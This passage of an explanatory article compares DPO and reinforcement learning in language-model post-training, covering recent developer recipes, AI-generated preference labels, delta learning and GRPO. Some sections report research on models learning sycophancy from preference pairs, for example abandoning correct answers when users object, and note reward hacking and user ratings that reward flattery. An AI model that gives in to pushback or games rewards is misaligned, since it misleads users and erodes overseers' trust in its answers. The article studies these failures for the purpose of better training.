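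Lambert concludes that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data, which fits Ivison and colleagues' results. A better reason to use a variant is a specific fault that a developer has observed. Adding an SFT term makes sense if good responses are becoming much less likely, and KTO makes sense if the only feedback is on single answers. For the refusal failure, the most effective fix that Razin and colleagues tested was to remove most of the preference pairs and keep the loss unchanged.

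## Where do DPO and reinforcement learning fit in training today?

Developers now often use both methods on the same model. They apply DPO after SFT to cover a wide range of requests, then use reinforcement learning mainly for tasks where a program can check the answer. Some developers of small models stop after DPO, while NVIDIA lists no DPO stage for one of its recent text models.

This order took shape quickly. Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 made DPO popular in late 2023, and researchers spent much of 2024 refining it. Lambert compares the excitement to that around reinforcement learning a year later. By January 2025, the Allen Institute was training its OLMo 2 models with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025).

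### What developers report

*Olmo 3* keeps the same three stages. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter model, and Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) covers a family of small models. NVIDIA's reports include *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), on a model that also handles images and video, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), on a text model for reasoning and agent tasks.

| Model | Preference and reinforcement learning stages, in order |
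|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | Anchored preference optimisation, a DPO variant |
| LFM2 | Length-normalised DPO and related losses |
| Olmo 3 | DPO; reinforcement learning, mostly on verifiable rewards |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | DPO combined with a loss on single good or bad answers; four rounds of reinforcement learning |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards; reinforcement learning on software engineering; RLHF |

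Two of these entries differ from Lambert's summary of the field. Lambert lists a final reinforcement learning pass for LFM2, but the technical report goes straight from preference training to merging, which combines the weights of several trained versions. Lambert describes a mixed offline preference stage for Nemotron 3 in general, while NVIDIA's reports describe one for the multimodal model, with labels that came from checking whether answers about images were correct.

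NVIDIA was still using RLHF in the autumn of 2026. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes an "alignment teacher", a model trained for chat and human preferences mainly with RLHF. The reward model is a language model that reasons before it scores. This model compares each of the policy's responses with a fixed response from Google's open Gemma 4 model, and the reward is an average over several criteria.

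The largest companies' training methods are harder to establish. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes reinforcement learning on several reward signals, and DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model to make R1-Zero. Both models date from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show what these companies do now. They also don't show whether Anthropic, Google or Alibaba's Qwen team uses DPO. Lambert says only that DPO seems to come up infrequently at the frontier.

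### Preference labels from AI models

In most of these recipes, the preference labels come from other models. UltraFeedback, labelled by GPT-4, was the first prominent open dataset of this kind, according to Lambert. For Tülu 3, the Allen Institute collected responses to 271,000 prompts from a range of strong models and had GPT-4o score them. For each prompt, the highest-scoring response was labelled "chosen" and a lower-scoring one "rejected". The scoring alone cost about $10,000, far less than the same number of human judgements would have cost.

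Liquid AI relied more on responses from its own model. For each of about a million conversations, it sampled five responses from the SFT model, added any responses already in the dataset, and had a panel of language models score them. When two scores tied, it preferred the SFT model's own response, to keep the data close to what the policy writes. About 700,000 conversations remained after filtering. The loss divides each implicit reward by the length of the response, so in a 300-token response, Liquid AI's beta of 5 gives each token's log-ratio a weight of only 5/300, or about 0.017.

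A better judge and better responses don't always produce better preference data for DPO. When the Olmo team replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and updated the models that wrote the responses, the average score after DPO was 55.4, compared with 55.5 for the older data. The team suspected that all the responses were now good, which left little contrast within each pair. Including weaker models raised the average to 56.3, and always using the worst response as the rejected one raised it to 57.4.

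### Delta Learning

That change is based on *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which proposes that the difference in quality between the two responses in a pair can improve a model even when the chosen response is no better than what the model already writes.

They first tested this on a trivial feature, the number of sections with bold headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 such sections per response. SFT on responses with three sections lowered the average to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO on pairs in which the preferred response had three sections and the other had two raised it to 81.1, and the model soon turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the average to 1.1, and using pairs in which both responses had three sections left it nearly unchanged at 6.1.

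Their main experiment started from the 8-billion-parameter SFT version of Tülu 3, which averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks. They kept Tülu 3's prompts but discarded its responses and GPT-4o's labels. Qwen 2.5 3B generated every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B generated every rejected one, and no judge compared them.

| Preference data for DPO | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Average after training |
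|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | Several strong models | 63.0 |

Training on the best of these datasets worked as well as training on the original, even though its chosen responses came from a model about as good as the one being trained. Model size was also a good substitute for a judge's labels. When Geng and colleagues asked GPT-4o to label the same pairs, it chose the larger model's response 80.5% of the time.

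DPO's own mathematics helps to explain how a student can overtake both of its teachers. Suppose one model writes every chosen response, with probabilities $p_C$, and another writes every rejected one, with probabilities $p_R$. The reward that best explains the labels is then $\log(p_C/p_R)$. Putting it into the formula for the best policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

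For example, on a question with one right answer and one wrong one, the student might be right 50% of the time, the stronger teacher 30% and the weaker teacher 10%. Imitating the stronger teacher would pull the student down towards 30%. But the stronger teacher's odds of being right are 3.9 times the weaker one's, so at a beta of 1 the best policy has 3.9 times the student's odds and is right 79% of the time. A smaller beta would raise that further. The bold headings became more common for much the same reason.

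The teachers' mistakes could swamp this benefit, since the ratio amplifies any habit the stronger teacher has more of. Geng and colleagues studied the risk in a simple classifier, where each model is a direction in space and its quality is the cosine of its angle with the correct direction. If the student has quality $\alpha_0$ and the teachers $\alpha_C$ and $\alpha_R$, the useful part of the signal is

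$$(\alpha_C - \alpha_R)(1 - \alpha_0^2).$$

It is positive whenever the chosen teacher is better than the rejected one, even if the student is better than both. With many dimensions, the teachers' errors usually point in directions unrelated to the student's, so for a while training improves the student faster than it adds new errors. The proof covers a classifier with a simplified loss, not language models, but it fits the results.

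The quality of the chosen responses still matters up to a point. Across 21 pairings of Qwen models, results improved as the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Chosen responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a much weaker model than the student, helped less than the gap would predict. Pairing Qwen 72B with the 14- or 32-billion-parameter version made the student worse. Both responses in those pairs were much better than the student's own, and both became less likely during training, a harmful case of likelihood displacement.

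Hugging Face and the Allen Institute adopted the method for reasoning models, using Qwen3-32B to write the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B to write the rejected ones. In the Olmo team's tests on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, further SFT on the chosen responses lowered the model's average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

### An unwanted habit in the pairs

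If DPO rewards whatever the stronger teacher does more often, the student will pick up the teacher's faults as well as its skills. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that this happened to Olmo 3. They asked factual questions that the models answered correctly, then objected with messages such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The 7-billion-parameter Olmo gave up its correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. The rate stayed about the same after the later reinforcement learning.

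Qwen3-32B gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. A model trained with DPO on only the pairs of their responses gave in 35% of the time, and swapping the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs reduced the rate to 0.6%. The pairs that GPT-4.1 judged, drawn from 23 models, had less than half the effect of the full dataset.

A developer would struggle to find this sycophancy by reading the data. Only 11 of about 260,000 examples involve a user correcting a fact, and none shows the model giving up a correct answer. Removing up to 60,000 suspicious examples had little effect. Six other preference losses, including IPO, KTO and SimPO, produced at least as much sycophancy as DPO. It is more practical to test the two teacher models for such habits before generating any pairs, or to draw the chosen responses from many models.

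### Verifiable rewards and GRPO

A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, so it needs neither preference pairs nor a reward model. During Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, separate programs compare mathematical answers with known solutions, run code against tests, and check whether responses follow exact instructions in the prompt. Open-ended chat has no such check, so this part of the training still depends on scores from 0 to 1 that Qwen3-32B assigns, which can be wrong.

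The Olmo team used a modified version of GRPO, or group relative policy optimization. If the policy writes $G$ responses to a prompt, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = r(x, y_i) - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r(x, y_j).$$

Suppose two of eight answers to a mathematics problem are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, and the update uses a clipped ratio like PPO's. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. The Olmo team discards such groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full.

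Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This raises the advantage of a correct answer from 0.875 to 2.65 when it is the only correct one out of eight, but only from 0.5 to 1 when half the answers are correct. The team left this step out because it gives too much weight to questions that are very easy or very hard.

GRPO uses the group's average reward as the baseline instead of PPO's value network, but it can't assign credit within a response. In the Python loop example, GRPO would give the same advantage to the token for the correct cause and the token that led to a bad fix.

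These changes remove most of what made PPO unattractive in 2023. PPO needs 280 GB in the earlier memory tally for a 7-billion-parameter model. Dropping the value network reduces this to 154 GB, and replacing the reward model with a check reduces it to 140 GB, the same as DPO. The Olmo team also dropped the KL penalty, which makes the reference model unnecessary and reduces the total to 126 GB, the same as SFT. In their experience, this did not destabilise training or lead to over-optimisation.

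But the tally leaves out the copies of the policy that write the responses, and generating text during training still takes a lot of compute. Olmo 3's reasoning models wrote more than 10,000 tokens per response on average. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the team used 20 machines to generate text and 8 to train, and the training machines still spent 75% of their time waiting. Testing a full set of learning rates for DPO took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs for each run, while the first reinforcement learning run took about five days. The team later extended that run by 21 days on 224 GPUs, adding roughly 113,000 GPU-hours.

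### Why reasoning and agent training favour online methods

Developers generate all these samples because a long solution gives the policy many chances to make its own mistakes. Fresh samples contain the policy's current errors, while a fixed pair contains errors that some other model made, perhaps months earlier. As the policy improves, it also starts to produce a few correct answers to problems it never used to solve, and it can learn from those.

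For agents, each action also changes what the model sees next. A recorded web search contains the results of another model's queries, but not what the current model's own query would have returned. Online training runs that query and uses the actual results. In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, online DPO did about as well as GRPO, which suggests that training on the current model's own outputs matters more than the choice between GRPO and the DPO loss.

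Imitation through SFT is not an easy substitute for reinforcement learning, either. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) compares reinforcement learning from a model that had made about three passes through its SFT data with continuing SFT to about five passes. Reinforcement learning matched or beat the longer SFT in every domain tested.

It can also improve one skill at the expense of others. When the Olmo team trained only on exact instructions, scores rose on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows such instructions, but fell on AlpacaEval. Training on a mixture of domains avoided this. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that training on all tasks at once was more stable than training in stages, and less prone to reward hacking, where a model gains reward without doing the task properly.

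### Three choices

DPO is the natural choice for a small company that has about 650 preference pairs showing the tone it wants from a support assistant, and no plans to collect more. Reinforcement learning would need a reward model because no program can check tone, and Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. DPO has to work with the same scarce data, but it takes one short training run and doesn't need a system for generating text.

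*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) describes a project of this size. The researchers had 647 pairs, 447 of them about style, and held back 98 for testing. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with LoRA on the other 549 and used the SFT version as the reference model. They added an SFT term to the loss. They also averaged log-probabilities over tokens, because otherwise length alone would have distinguished the chosen style responses from the rejected ones. Some abilities suffered more than others, so the company should also test skills that its pairs don't cover. It should stop training early and read new answers from several checkpoints, because a preference for slightly warmer replies could make the model gush, just as a preference for three headings over two can produce 81 headings.

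A team training a coding model should start with GRPO or a similar method if it has unit tests. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) shows that this doesn't require retraining the whole network. The researchers trained only a small LoRA adapter on a 120-billion-parameter model, with no SFT stage and no KL penalty. Success on SWE-bench Pro V2, a software engineering benchmark, rose from 86.9% to 92.1%.

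The team first needs to check that its model sometimes succeeds. If none of eight programs passes every test, an all-or-nothing reward gives no signal. Rewarding the share of tests passed would help, because a program that passes six tests out of ten would then score higher than one that passes two. SFT on working solutions would also help. The team also needs to check the tests, because training will reinforce any incorrect program that passes them. When the Olmo team generated tests, it kept only problems whose reference solution passed more than 80% of them, then deleted the tests that the solution failed. If each attempt is slow or expensive, as in OffSeeker's web searches, offline DPO on recorded successes and failures is a reasonable fallback.

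The developer of a general assistant, with a large budget and a steady flow of feedback, can use both methods. After SFT, it can run DPO on a broad set of preference pairs, then reinforcement learning with automatic checks for mathematics, code and exact instructions and a reward model for everything else. The reward model is worth using here because the developer can keep retraining it on the policy's latest responses. Online DPO could replace GRPO in the part that uses the reward model. The developer should also keep some human evaluation separate from the training signal, since the GPT-4o episode showed that user ratings can reward flattery.

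### Is DPO the way to a good model but not the best one?

Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, thinks DPO produces a solid model but not the best one. He thinks it works well in recipes like Olmo's, where the training data come from many different teachers, but that most large labs have the engineers to run methods that can produce better models.

Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, which answers without a long written chain of reasoning, gives some support for this. Its scores after each stage were:

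| Benchmark | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general chat) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO more than doubled the mathematics score, and reinforcement learning more than doubled it again. Reinforcement learning also kept improving scores for longer. The extra 21 days of training raised the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from 47.6 to 68.1 on IFBench, a harder test of following exact instructions. With DPO, scores on some benchmarks stopped improving or fell after 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs.

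On general chat, though, DPO produced the best score and reinforcement learning gave some of it back. Reinforcement learning also didn't make DPO redundant. The Olmo team trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with each combination of stages:

| Stages | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

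These are single runs with only 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, so DPO's 0.8-point lead over reinforcement learning means little, and longer training might have closed the gap. The 2.2-point gain from using DPO before reinforcement learning is more persuasive, because the model with DPO scored higher on eight of the ten benchmarks and at most half a point lower on the other two. DPO had also raised the chance of getting at least one correct answer in up to 32 attempts at AIME problems, which gives reinforcement learning more correct answers to reinforce.

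A model's scores after DPO are a poor guide to how well it will do after reinforcement learning. For the Instruct models, the team limited the length difference between chosen and rejected responses in the chat data to 100 tokens. This shortened answers and lowered mathematics scores after DPO, but the model did better after reinforcement learning, possibly because more of its solutions fitted within the 8,000-token limit.

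Lambert's judgement therefore holds up best for models whose training ends with DPO. The best Olmo models were trained with both DPO and reinforcement learning, and Nemotron 3 Nano Omni was also trained with DPO before reinforcement learning. Lambert suspects that DPO contributes less in cleaner recipes with fewer teachers. The Olmo experiments can't settle this because every run started from the same kind of mixed SFT data.
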